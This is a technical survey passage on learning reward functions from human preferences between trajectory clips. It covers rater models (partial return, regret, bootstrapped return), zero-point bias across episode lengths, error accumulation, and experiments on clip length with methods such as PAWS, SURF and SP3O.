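Regret-based methods assume that raters recognise good decisions. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* objects that people build AI systems partly to make decisions they cannot make well themselves.

It also shows how the regret model can fail when raters judge only the rewards they see. Suppose an agent in a good state gets a slightly negative reward for staying and zero for leaving, but leaving leads to a bad state where every step has a reward of -1. If clips are one step long, these raters prefer the clip in which the agent leaves, because it ends before the larger penalties begin. A program that assumes regret learns from this that leaving is the right decision, so its agent leaves, whereas a program that assumes partial return would learn the true rewards and its agent would stay.

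The alternative proposed in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* is the *bootstrapped return*, which adds the rater's own estimate of the future to the partial return. The score of an *L*-step clip is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{L-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_L),$$

where *V*(*s*L) is the return that the rater expects after the clip's final state. A rater who knows the grid gives clip A a score of −2 − 3 = −5 and clip B a score of −2 − 7 = −9. This gives the same prediction as regret because both clips start in the same state.

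Now suppose the rater wrongly believes a shortcut begins where clip B ends, leaving the agent only one step from the goal. Clip B's score rises to −2 − 1 = −3, and the rater chooses clip A with probability only 0.12. A program that assumes regret and correctly models the grid as having no shortcut would infer that something on that side of the grid is rewarding. A program that uses the bootstrapped model can instead attribute the choice to a mistaken belief.

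To separate the rater's goals from their beliefs, the program fits both *r* and *V* to the labels. It counts the reward *r* at every step and *V* only at the end of the clip. If two clips end in the same state, their *V* terms cancel, so only the rewards can explain a preference between them. Comparisons between clips with different endings then show what the rater expects to happen next. The agent learns from *r* alone, so it doesn't inherit the rater's belief in the shortcut.

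*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* proves that if *r* and *V* together reproduce a rater's preferences between clips, *r* matches the rater's long-run goals, no matter how inaccurate the beliefs behind *V* are. The proof assumes that raters prefer the clip whose imagined continuation they like better, and that the end of a clip affects the imagined future only temporarily. The second assumption excludes a rater who imagines one car wrecked for good and another driving on forever.

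Separating goals from beliefs takes many labels. In a simulation on a 5-by-5 grid, two raters wanted a robot to reach the same corner, but one believed the robot could walk through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The program recovered the same rewards from both raters, but it needed about 15,000 choices between clips of length 3 to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 3 to 5 seconds per choice, a person would need 12 to 21 hours to make that many.

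Learning was slower when the researchers multiplied one rater's *V* by 2, 4 or 8, and faster when all clips ended in the same state. Longer clips might also help, because the rewards inside a clip add up over more steps while *V* still counts only once.

### Which future does the rater imagine?

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, allow for raters who expect the agent to continue as it usually does instead of perfectly. They define the regret of an action as

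$$V^*(s) - Q^{\mu}(s,a),$$

where Q^μ(*s*, *a*) is the return expected if the agent takes action *a* and then continues under μ, the policy that produced the recording. If the agent in clip A usually turns back after two good steps, its regret is above 0, even though both steps shown were optimal.

Kim and colleagues apply this idea to language models, treating a partly written answer as a clip. They argue that people judge unfinished reasoning by imagining how it will continue and what the writer could have done instead. Their training method, RePO, favours steps the improved model would probably take, and also factors in how far the rest of the recorded answer departs from what that model would write.

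They compared RePO with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case of contrastive preference learning in which the clips are one step long and start in the same state. In a general test of answer quality with an AI judge, a small model won 37% of its comparisons when trained with RePO and 24% when trained with DPO, after correction for answer length.

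KTO, which uses separate good-or-bad labels and a model of how people weigh gains and losses, did better than RePO on another such test, scoring 30.4 against 27.1 with the small language model and 63.9 against 60.1 with a larger one. Regret is a strong contender for training language models, but the results do not show which model of human judgment is most accurate. The training preferences were synthetic, and the claim about how people judge unfinished reasoning rests on earlier psychological research.

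In another experiment, Kim and colleagues removed the last 16 to 80 tokens (words or parts of words) from correct solutions to maths problems and labelled the shortened versions as worse. This extra training raised the small model's accuracy on school maths problems from 72.6% to 77.7% with DPO, but barely changed it with RePO, from 80.5% to 80.3%. They conclude that RePO already favours complete solutions. That preference makes sense for answers, but a robot clip usually stops wherever the program happened to cut it, so its end point is unrelated to the robot's behaviour.

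### Using more of what the clip shows

Other preference models drop the assumption that raters judge each step separately. Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, let the reward for a step depend on what happens next:

$$\text{score}(\sigma) = \sum_t r(s_t,a_t \mid \sigma_{t:t+k}).$$

Here σ is the clip, and σ with the subscript *t*:*t* + *k* is the part from step *t* to step *t* + *k*. In the paper's example, an agent can take a gamble that wins 10% of the time or a safe option that always earns 0. By chance, the labelled clips contain more wins than losses. The usual model spreads the credit for a win over every step in the clip, including the decision to gamble, so it learns to rate gambling above the safe option.

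The hindsight model can learn one reward for a gamble that wins and another for one that loses, say 1 and −1. A neural network uses a large set of unlabelled recordings to estimate how often each outcome follows. The agent's reward for gambling is the average weighted by these estimates, 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8, so the safe option now looks better. Gao and colleagues report that the method produced robust rewards across various domains.

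This corrects for lucky clips but provides no information about what happens after a clip ends. Near the end of a clip, the model has fewer than *k* steps to look ahead, and at the last step it has none, so it has little information in very short clips. The averages also depend on the recorded agents. If those agents usually wasted a promising first move, that move may get a low reward even though a better agent could use it well.

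Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, look backwards instead. They score a clip as

$$\sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t,$$

where the reward r̂ₜ can depend on everything in the clip up to step *t*, and the weight *w*ₜ on the whole clip. This lets the model give more weight to a fall than to the uneventful steps around it. In their network the weights add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average. If one clip is better by the same amount at every step, its lead stays the same however long the clips are, whereas under the partial return model it grows with length.

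The researchers themselves labelled 100-step, 3-second clips, using between 100 and 1,000 pairs per dataset. For a four-legged robot in a maze, they marked a clip down if the robot moved away from the goal, even if it was closer to the goal than in the other clip. Their instructions therefore gave raters a reason to reject a clip like B.

| Average score | Usual reward model | Model with memory (LSTM) | Preference Transformer |
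|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, human labels | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| Maze, synthetic labels | 26 | 39 | 50 |
| Walking and hopping, human labels | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Robot arm, human labels | 73 | 69 | 75 |

Preference Transformer had a large advantage in the maze with both human and synthetic labels. The synthetic labels followed partial return exactly, so a better match to human judgement cannot explain the gain from 26 to 50. Kim and colleagues suggest that the history lets the model learn rewards that guide the agent more effectively. The agent's training takes only the reward r̂ₜ from the network, not the weights *w*ₜ, so any benefit from identifying decisive moments must come through the rewards learned alongside the weights.

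Some goals require a reward model with memory. Kim and colleagues used 300 human labels to teach a one-legged robot to do two backflips in a single jump. The reward had to depend on how many times the robot had already turned, and an agent trained with the usual reward model failed to learn the trick.

Early, Bewley and colleagues tested memory more directly in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022). In one task, a treasure had value only if the agent had first picked up a key, but the state contained only the agent's position. Their network carried forward a summary of earlier steps and reduced the mean squared error in predicted returns from 7.8 to 0.4. The agent also received this summary because it could not otherwise tell whether it had the key.

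The labels in that study were synthetic total returns for whole episodes, not comparisons of clips. Early and colleagues found that the memory model usually remained better than a memoryless one trained on clean labels until they had swapped at least 30% of the memory model's labels. But a memory can only help with short clips if they include the events it needs to remember. If a clip began after the agent had picked up the key, neither the rater nor the model would have that information.

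Flexible models may also need more data, because they can fit the same labels in more ways. Preference Transformer worked with a few hundred labels, but the LSTM did worse than the usual model on the robot arm. In the hardest maze, the LSTM scored 0 and the usual model scored 6.

### Changing how raters choose

Researchers can also keep a simple preference model and get raters to follow it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tried three ways of doing this in a delivery game like the one from 2022, with three-step clips. In one experiment, subjects saw each clip's partial return or regret, and in another they learned to calculate it themselves. The third experiment changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", it used "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

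| Intervention | Subjects per group | Choices closer to partial return? | Choices closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Yes | No clear change |
| Changing the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

Showing subjects the numbers can only test the principle, because calculating them requires the reward function that is supposed to be inferred from the labels. Training is more practical but harder to transfer. Subjects who had learned to calculate regret reported more difficulty concentrating in the new game than those who had learned partial return. There was also less room for improvement, because the untrained group already followed regret more closely than the trained group followed partial return.

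Training raters to fit the model did not always lead to better reward functions. Subjects trained to use partial return followed that model more closely, but the reward functions learned from their choices performed worse than those from the untrained group. The researchers say this is because different reward functions can explain the same partial-return preferences. For example, a rater who looks only at immediate outcomes calls clips A and B a tie, so the label no longer shows which way the goal lies. The question about decision-making preserves that information, provided the rater can tell which decision was better.

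Changing the question takes little effort, but its effects are hard to predict. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make subjects consider where each clip ended and what it earned, including any luck. The question significantly shifted choices towards the regret model, which ignores luck, but not towards the model it was meant to encourage.

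## How do rewards learned from clips add up over an episode?

Training fits the reward model to sums over clips, but the agent uses the model to maximise sums over whole episodes. The step from clips to episodes depends on three assumptions:

- Rewards add up. A fall costs the same amount whatever else happens in the episode, and ten good seconds are worth ten times as much as one.
- The reward for a step depends only on that step. Christiano and colleagues stretched this slightly for Atari games, where the reward depended on the last four observations, and history-dependent reward models drop it.
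- The clips cover the states that the agent will visit. The Pong agent that avoided losing points but never won any had a reward model trained only on clips from the start of training.

Adding up the learned rewards can work well. With 1,400 synthetic labels per robotics task, the 2017 agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards made learning easier by giving credit to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. But every episode in those tasks had the same length, which hides a serious problem.

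### A constant that clips cannot reveal

Labels on clips of equal length leave the zero point of the rewards open, as the first Bradley–Terry example showed. Adding a constant *c* to every step raises the partial return of each *L*-step clip by *cL*, which cancels:

$$(R_1 + cL) - (R_2 + cL) = R_1 - R_2.$$

But the return of an episode with *T* steps rises by *cT*. If all episodes have the same length, every policy gains the same amount and the best policy stays the best. In a variable-horizon task, where episodes can end after different numbers of steps, longer episodes gain more. Take an agent that loses 1 unit per step until it reaches a goal and can choose between two routes:

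| Constant added | Reward per step | 5-step route | 20-step route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −5 | −20 | Short |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| 2 | +1 | +5 | +20 | Long |

After adding 2 to each step's reward, the best policy is never to arrive. Adding a constant *c* to each step flips the ranking of a short and a long episode when *c* exceeds the short episode's lead in return divided by the difference in length, which here is 15/15 = 1. Subtracting a constant favors shorter episodes. If a robot earns 1 unit for every step it stays upright, subtracting 2 units from each step makes falling over immediately the best policy.

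*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for reward learning, includes two tasks that isolate this effect. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so the agent should keep going in the first task and end the episode in the second. Equal-length clips from before the ending always tie, so comparing them can't distinguish the two tasks.

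An algorithm may still get one of the tasks right by luck. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes the same problem in methods that learn from demonstrations. Many of these methods implicitly give a reward of 0 to the state that ends an episode. The agent then tends to prolong the episode if all other rewards are positive, and to end it as soon as possible if they are all negative.

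Variable episode lengths also make test results misleading. According to the documentation of imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations and preferences, an algorithm can solve some popular tasks of this kind by learning only whether the reward is positive or negative. One example is balancing a pole on a cart, where the episode ends when the pole falls. By default, the library stops with an error if someone runs the 2017 preference method on a task with variable episode lengths.

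### When the labels cannot determine the best policy

Knox and colleagues studied this problem more generally in 2022. They proved that if raters judge by partial return, there are three situations in which even infinitely many labels, covering every possible pair of clips of a given length, can be insufficient to find the optimal policies. One is variable episode length, for the reason just given.

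Labels without any noise can give the order of outcomes but not the distances between them. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble that wins or loses with equal probability. A loss is worth -10, so the gamble is worth taking only if a win is worth more than 10. A rater who always picks the higher partial return ranks the win above the safe option and the safe option above the loss, whether a win is worth 9 or 11, so these labels don't show whether the agent should gamble.

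Under the Bradley–Terry model, the rate of a rater's occasional errors reveals those distances. When comparing a win with the safe option, the rater would choose the safe option about once in 8,100 comparisons if the win's reward is 9 and once in 60,000 if it is 11. In theory, that difference is enough to tell the two rewards apart, but nobody will collect so many labels.

Knox and colleagues also tested gambles of this kind with 3,000 synthetic labels on 3-step clips, using ten small grids for each set of payoffs. When a win paid 1,000 and a loss cost 50, a program based on partial return did not find a near-optimal policy in any of the ten grids, even with Bradley–Terry noise in the labels. A program based on segment regret, trained on labels that followed regret, found one in all ten.

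A similar failure can occur without chance events. Say an agent can leave a building at once for a reward of −10, or take a two-step detour. If each detour step gives −4, the detour is better, with a total of −8. If each step gives −6, the detour is worse, with a total of −12. A noiseless rater who sees one-step clips prefers a detour step to the direct exit in both cases. Two-step clips would show the whole detour and reveal which route is better, but a three-step detour could then cause the same problem. Knox and colleagues show how to build such a task for any fixed clip length.

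Labels on one-step clips cannot reveal an unknown discount factor. Suppose one option gives a reward of 1 now and another gives a reward of 3 two steps later. The later reward is worth 2.43 at a discount factor of 0.9 per step, which makes waiting better, but only 0.75 at a factor of 0.5, which makes waiting worse. A one-step clip contains only an immediate reward, so its label is the same for both factors, and researchers have to supply the discount factor themselves.

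Knox and colleagues also proved that the regret model avoids all three failures, because a clip has zero regret only if every decision in it was optimal. This helps only if raters judge clips by regret.

### Ways to fix the zero point

The simplest remedy is to give all episodes the same length. Christiano and colleagues did this because the moment when an episode ends can reveal the goal. In the robotics tasks, the episode no longer ended when the robot fell over. Instead, the robot received a penalty, which the agent had to learn. In the Atari games, they hid the ends of lives and episodes from the agent, so play looked like one continuous episode.

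If every episode in the route example lasts 20 steps, an agent on the short route spends 15 of them waiting at the goal. If waiting earns 0, the returns are still −5 and −20. Adding 2 to every step changes them to 35 and 20, so the short route still leads by 15. The method assumes that waiting at the goal has a sensible value and that raters see enough of it for the model to learn that value. If no clip shows the agent at the goal, the model can only extrapolate from other states.

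Normalisation sets the zero point of the reward without any input from raters. Christiano and colleagues shifted rewards to a mean of zero, which was harmless with fixed-length episodes. In a variable-horizon task, the same shift would amount to assuming that an average step is worth nothing. If every step towards a goal has a reward of -1, subtracting the mean makes each reward 0, and the agent has no reason to reach the goal quickly.

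Other systems limit each reward to a fixed range, as PEBBLE does, or penalise large weights in the network. Knox and colleagues point out that these choices also set the zero point of the reward, but that the papers that use them do not discuss what this assumes about the goal.

Their own remedy is to let clips run past the end of the episode into blank steps with zero reward. Suppose that in one 3-step clip from the route task, the agent reaches the goal on its first step and two blank steps follow, while in another it arrives on the third step. The partial returns are −1 and −3, so the model predicts that a rater prefers the early arrival with probability 0.88. If the reward model had wrongly added 2 to every real step, the sums would be +1 and +3, and the predicted probability would drop to 0.12. Labels can reveal this error because the two clips contain different numbers of real steps.

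In the delivery experiment, Knox and colleagues first collected 1,437 human preferences without any early-ending clips. On a scale where 0 is random driving and 1 is optimal, the policy learned from them under the partial return model scored −12.7, while the regret model's policy scored 0.999.

The researchers then made early-ending clips by taking clips that finished at a destination or a sheep, removing the first one or two steps, and adding blank steps at the end. With these clips in the data, both models produced near-optimal driving. When the researchers removed only these clips, the partial return score went back to −12.7.

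The remedy assumes that raters give no value to the time after an episode ends. Knox and colleagues doubt that this is always true, since a robot that finishes early might be free to do something else useful.

In their 2024 paper, Knox and colleagues used loops, such as stepping forward and back, to predict the direction of the remaining bias. An agent that doesn't discount will never finish if the learned rewards around any loop add up to a positive number, and will always try to finish if the sums for all loops are negative. Agents that used the learned function as a reward performed differently from agents that chose the highest-valued action in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and 73 of these fitted the pattern expected from the loops. The researchers warn that even with the blank steps, agents commonly have an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid endings.

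Scores for single clips would also fix the zero point, since adding a constant changes a clip's total. So would the thumbs-up ratings that Liu and colleagues analyse. But Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. When they replaced the synthetic comparisons with the true total reward of each clip, the robotics agents did much worse, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. In the Atari games, neither kind of label was consistently better.

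### Small errors over a thousand steps

A reward model can also be wrong about one kind of behaviour and right about the rest. Suppose it overrates a shuffling gait by 0.005 per step compared with proper running. Over a 50-step clip, the error adds up to 0.25. If the two gaits are equally good, the model predicts that a rater will choose the shuffle with probability 0.56 instead of 0.50. Detecting this difference reliably would take about 500 labels on such pairs, and the 2017 study collected 700 labels for a whole robotics task.

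Over 1,000 steps the error is 5. Whether this matters depends on how the true difference between the policies grows. If running is truly better by 0.01 per step, it leads by 10 over the episode, and the error only halves that lead, just as it does in a clip. But suppose the gaits earn the same per step and the shuffling robot falls once per episode, at a cost of 4:

| Steps | Accumulated error | Cost of one fall | Higher predicted sum |
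|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25 | 4 | Running |
| 400 | 2 | 4 | Running |
| 800 | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| 1,000 | 5 | 4 | Shuffling |

The model ranks a clip with the fall correctly but ranks the full episode incorrectly. A steady error reverses the ranking of two policies when its total over the episode exceeds the true difference between their returns. This is most likely when the difference comes from a rare but important event, because the penalty for that event doesn't grow with episode length as the total error does.

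Errors that vary at random from step to step add up to much less. If each step were wrong by 0.005 in a random direction, the total error after 1,000 steps would typically be about 0.16. But a steady gait repeats similar steps, and a neural network tends to make the same error on each of them. Training the agent to maximise predicted reward also pushes it towards behaviour whose reward the model overestimates.

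Discounting reduces the accumulated error. With the discount factor of 0.995 that Christiano and colleagues used, 1,000 steps carry the weight of only about 199 undiscounted steps, so the error adds up to about 1 instead of 5. But discounting also gives less weight to a fall far in the future.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, give a mathematical bound on the accumulated error. They fit per-step rewards to the total rewards of *n* recorded episodes of *H* steps, with totals scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With high probability, the error in any policy's predicted return is at most proportional to

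$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where |ℛ| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the allowed probability of failure. *C* measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy reaches a state and takes a given action there, and how often the recorded agent did the same. To keep this guarantee when episodes become twice as long, one needs eight times as many recordings.

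The bound depends on the coverage of single steps, not entire episodes, and the two can differ enormously. Suppose the recorded agent tossed a coin to choose between two actions at each of 100 steps, the actions did not affect the next state, and the new policy always takes the first action. Only about one in 10³⁰ recorded episodes would match the new policy throughout, but each step of such an episode appears in half the recordings, so *C* is only 2.

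Jia and colleagues extend the result to Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole trajectories. They don't analyse shorter clips, but the result suggests that no single clip has to resemble the agent's future episodes, as long as the clips together show the steps those episodes will contain. If the agent reaches a state that never appears in the recordings, *C* is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

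### Using clip sums to train the policy

Credit assignment within clips remains a problem even when the zero point is right. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by also training the model to predict the reasons that accompany a preference. PAWS, a method by Taranovic and colleagues, instead avoids using single-step values.

One argument is that most methods train a reward model on whole clips but then use it to score single steps. Suppose two steps of a clip should get rewards of 0.5 each, but the model has learned 2 and −1. Both pairs sum to 1, so they explain the clip's label equally well. But an algorithm that trains the policy step by step will treat the first action as excellent and the second as a mistake.

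PAWS works with a fixed set of recordings and fits an advantage to each step, using the usual preference formula. It then trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on those from better clips. The policy π maximises

$$\sum_{\text{clips}} \exp\!\left(\frac{A(\text{clip})}{\lambda}\right) \sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where *A*(clip) is the sum of the learned advantages in the clip and λ controls how strongly the policy favours the best clips. With λ = 1, both actions in the example get a weight of e¹, or 2.7. A step-by-step version would give them weights of e² and e⁻¹, so the first would count 20 times as much as the second because of an arbitrary split.

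This also removes the zero-point problem, because adding a constant to every step's reward multiplies the weights of all equal-length clips by the same number, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

Taranovic and colleagues tested PAWS on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, using 64-step clips and synthetic labels. The table gives average success rates. The results in the step-by-step rows come from the same kind of advantage model that PAWS uses. Where two figures appear, the first is for a simple network and the second is for a transformer.

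| Method | 50 preferences | 500 preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating all recordings equally | 46% | 57% |
| Contrastive preference learning | 43% | 68% |
| Preference Transformer | 50% | 74% |
| Step-by-step weights | 40%, 44% | 67%, 63% |
| PAWS | 51%, 52% | 78%, 78% |

Clip-level weights therefore raised success by 11 to 15 percentage points with 500 preferences. With 50, PAWS was barely ahead of Preference Transformer.

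Two further tests support the explanation. When the researchers varied clip length but kept the amount of labelled behaviour roughly constant, the step-by-step method got much worse as clips grew from 1 to about 16 steps and stayed poor for longer clips, while PAWS was far more stable. They also trained one advantage model on 64-step clips and used its sums over shorter pieces to train the policy. Success fell from 78.2% with 64-step pieces to 75.8% with 32 steps, 69.9% with 16 and 64.3% with 8.

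In a small test with human labels, ten people each compared 50 pairs of clips for two of the tasks. The better version of PAWS succeeded at opening a door 86% of the time, compared with 77% for the best alternative. For pressing a button, the figures were 57% and 55%, a difference within the margin of error. This test did not include the step-by-step version, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the clip-level weights.

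The simulations also suited PAWS because the recordings came from four policies of different skill, so a clip was usually good or bad throughout. PAWS gives every action in a clip the same weight, so it would also imitate a bad action in an otherwise excellent clip. Taranovic and colleagues expect step-by-step weights to do better when the quality of actions varies a lot within clips.

PAWS also depends on what the labels mean. It never adds up rewards over an episode, so the labels must reflect the long-term effects of each action. The synthetic labels did, because they came from an expert policy's advantages. If raters looked only at the rewards inside a clip, PAWS would learn to imitate the car that speeds towards a wall just out of view. Assmus and colleagues also train a policy on clip preferences without a reward model, but they use a different method.

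### Clips of unequal length

If two clips have *L*₁ and *L*₂ steps, adding a constant *c* to the reward at every step changes the difference between their sums by *c*(*L*₁ − *L*₂). When the lengths differ, the labels therefore contain information about the reward's zero point, as they did with early-ending clips. This information is correct only if raters judge clips by their total reward.

Suppose one cheetah earns 0.5 per step in a 50-step clip and another earns 0.6 per step in a 40-step clip. The totals are 25 and 24, so the usual model predicts that a rater prefers the slower cheetah with probability 0.73. A rater asked which cheetah runs faster would choose the second. Training can fit that answer by lowering every per-step reward by 0.2, which changes the totals to 15 and 16. In a variable-horizon task, the lower rewards would give the agent more incentive to end episodes early, although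 the rater expressed no opinion about episode length.

Dividing each sum by the clip's length gives averages of 0.5 and 0.6, which favour the faster cheetah. If all clips have the same length, the division changes only the scale of the rewards. If the lengths differ, it changes the goal from a high total to a high average. A delivery robot that earns 10 units in 10 steps and stops has a higher average than one that earns 30 units in 60 steps, but a lower total. The constant also cancels again, because adding *c* to the reward at every step raises both averages by *c*.

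The division would also undo the benefit of clips that end early. In the route task, the agent that arrives after one step has a total of −1, and the agent that arrives after three has a total of −3. Dividing each total by the number of real steps gives −1 for both, so the label no longer shows that arriving sooner is better. Counting the blank steps as part of the clip avoids this, since the averages are then −0.33 and −1.

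## Which clip lengths have worked best in experiments?

No single length has worked best, partly because researchers disagree about what to hold fixed in a fair comparison. For example, consider clips of 1 and 50 steps, where each label compares two clips. If each length gets 300 labels, the rater sees 600 steps in the short clips and 30,000 in the long ones. If the rater sees 30,000 steps at each length, the short clips get 15,000 labels and the long ones get 300.

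When Christiano and colleagues tested single frames against clips, they used the same number of labels for each, and most later experiments have also done this. All the experiments below that varied clip length used synthetic labels.

### Equal numbers of labels

Knox and colleagues tested the widest range of datasets in 2022. They used clips of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 10 and 20 steps in 30 small grid tasks (100 according to the plot captions), with 3 to 3,000 labels. Each clip started in a random square and consisted of random moves. A program labelled pairs of clips by partial return or by segment regret, with or without Bradley–Terry noise. The reward learner used the same preference model as the labelling program.

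The researchers counted the grids in which the learned reward led to near-optimal behaviour. They used Kendall's tau to check whether longer clips did better. Tau is 1 if performance always rises with length, −1 if it always falls, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.80 means the longer of two clip lengths did better in 90% of comparisons.

| Labels follow | Noise | Mean tau | Longer clips did better | Size of the effect |
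|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | No | 0.80 | 90% | Large |
| Partial return | Yes | 0.51 | 76% | Smaller but visible |
| Segment regret | No | 0.25 | 63% | Not significant |
| Segment regret | Yes | 0.47 | 74% | Significant but minor |

Knox and colleagues suspect that longer clips make credit assignment harder but cover more combinations of events, which makes each label more likely to add new information. Those effects would apply to both preference models, but longer clips helped mainly with partial return.

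The known weaknesses of the partial return model are a better explanation. Noiseless labels on one-step clips reveal only the order of the rewards, while labels on longer clips also reveal how sums of rewards compare, such as the total for a two-step detour and the reward for a direct exit. Longer clips are also more likely to run past the end of an episode into blank steps, which fix the zero point of the reward. A one-step clip that starts before the end cannot contain a blank step. In a separate test with 3-step clips, leaving out the clips that ended early hurt the partial return model but not the regret model. Longer clips may therefore have helped in these grids partly because more of them included the end of an episode.

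In tests of *LEMUR*, the method for tasks with several objectives, the best clip length depended on how long the agents trained. Two simulated raters judged a running cheetah, one favouring speed and the other a slow, energy-saving gait. Each gave 300 labels on clips of 1, 35 or 50 steps. Agents trained on the shorter clips learned faster at first but levelled off after about 200,000 training steps. Those trained on 50-step clips then overtook them and kept improving.

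The paper suggests that longer clips give the reward model more context. They also cover more behaviour, but that alone can't explain the result, because the 35-step clips showed 70% as much footage as the 50-step ones and performance still levelled off as it did with single steps. With only five runs per length, chance may have played a part. In the same setting, choosing the most uncertain pairs from ten times as many candidates improved performance modestly, and less than longer clips did.

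The benefit of longer clips is less clear beyond 50 steps. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, compared clips of 50 and 200 steps. Their method trains a second network to predict what the agent will encounter next, checks which earlier steps that network relies on most, and pushes the reward model to give those steps a larger share of the clip's total reward. This is meant to help with credit assignment, which should matter most in long clips. The method performed about as well with 200-step clips as with 50-step clips, and so did PEBBLE, the method it builds on.

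Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, expected longer clips to help because they contain more context. Their agent learns *offline*, meaning only from a fixed set of recordings. It first learns a general description of how behaviour unfolds from these, then uses preferences to find the behaviour that the rater wants. The table gives its average scores on four tasks with a simulated two-legged walker.

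| Task | 25 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 874 | 937 | 951 | 962 |
| Stand | 978 | 987 | 982 | 980 |
| Run | 495 | 491 | 497 | 504 |
| Flip | 758 | 665 | 806 | 606 |
| Average | 776 | 770 | 809 | 763 |

Only walking scores rose steadily with clip length. Flipping scores varied more, but in no clear order, and were lowest with 200-step clips. Yang and colleagues suggest that length matters little here because walking and running are repetitive, so a short clip shows most of what a long one would. Their method also averages a clip's features instead of adding them up, so if one clip leads another by the same amount at every step, the lead does not grow with length. The same is true of Preference Transformer.

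In the same paper, the researchers also reduced the footage more drastically. The main experiments used 2,000 pairs of 200-step clips, or up to 800,000 different steps. In another set of experiments, they made 2,000 pairs from only 400 clips of 25 steps, or 10,000 different steps. The average score fell from 763 to 699 for the walker and from 847 to 826 for a four-legged robot, but rose from 622 to 645 for the cheetah. For a task with a distant goal, finding a room in a maze, it fell from 571 to 501.

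Yang and colleagues attribute the weak maze results partly to short clips, which often don't show whether the agent is heading towards the goal. But longer clips cannot make up for places that are missing from the data. Even with 200-step clips, the agent scored only 6 on one of the four rooms, because the recordings rarely included that room.

### Cutting shorter clips from labelled ones

Researchers can also vary clip length after a rater has compared the clips. *SURF* (2022) cuts a shorter run of consecutive steps from each clip in a labelled pair, gives the new pair the original label, and trains the reward model on it. This assumes that a person who prefers one clip would probably still prefer it if both clips were slightly shifted or shortened.

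This produces many training examples from one answer, but it doesn't add any new judgments from the rater. Its main benefit is that it makes the reward model less likely to depend on exactly where a clip starts or stops.

The assumption is less likely to hold for shorter crops. If a clip loses a comparison because the cheetah stumbles in the last five steps, a crop without those steps keeps the unfavourable label but omits the stumble. The reward model may then learn to assign low reward to the running that came before it.

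Cropping can also make a reward model overestimate a steady difference in reward between two clips. If one 50-step clip earns 0.1 more reward per step than another, raters would prefer it 99.3% of the time. If raters judged the crops afresh, they would prefer the better one 98.2% of the time at 40 steps, but only 73% at 10 steps. Because the crops keep the full clips' label, the labels still favour the better clip 99.3% of the time. A reward model trained only on the 10-step crops would therefore infer a difference of 0.5 per step, five times too large.

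In Verma and Metcalf's comparisons, which measured each method against an agent trained on the true reward, SURF scored 0.55 on locomotion tasks and PEBBLE scored 0.48. Both scored 0.56 on robot-arm tasks. Besides cropping clips, SURF trains on unlabelled pairs, using the reward model's confident predictions as labels, so these figures do not isolate the effect of cropping.

### Equal amounts of footage

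Assmus and colleagues held the footage fixed, as Taranovic and colleagues had approximately done in their test of PAWS. The theoretical studies of cumulative regret also hold it fixed.

SP3O, a method from Assmus and colleagues, trains a policy from clip comparisons without a reward model. It records episodes, cuts them into clips and collects many comparisons of each pair. If one clip wins 30 times out of 50, its estimated probability of winning is 0.6, and inverting the logistic function gives a score difference of about 0.41. The method then makes the actions in the better clip more likely and those in the worse clip less likely, while limiting how far the policy can move in one update.

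#### A rater who estimates the future

SP3O assumes that raters consider both what a clip shows and what they expect to follow. A clip of *L* steps has the score

$$\sum_{t=1}^{L-1}\gamma^{t-1}r_t+\gamma^{L-1}\hat Q(s_L,a_L),$$

where γ is the discount factor and Q̂ is the rater's estimate of the return from the last step onward. The estimate can be wrong by up to ν.

This resembles the bootstrapped return, except that the rater expects the agent to keep following its current policy. Assmus and colleagues argue that this is easier for people than segment regret, because a rater only has to extend the behaviour on the screen and doesn't need to know what the best policy would do.

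#### From clips to episodes

If the rater's estimates are exact, improving the score of clips also improves the return of whole episodes. Assmus and colleagues prove that

$$\nabla J_{\text{episode}}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma^L}\,\nabla J_{\text{clip}}.$$

Here *J* is the expected score, and the gradient ∇*J* is the direction in which a small change to the policy raises *J* fastest. The two gradients point the same way and differ only in size. With a discount factor of 0.9, their sizes differ by a factor of 10 for one-step clips, 1.5 for 10-step clips and 1.03 for 35-step clips.

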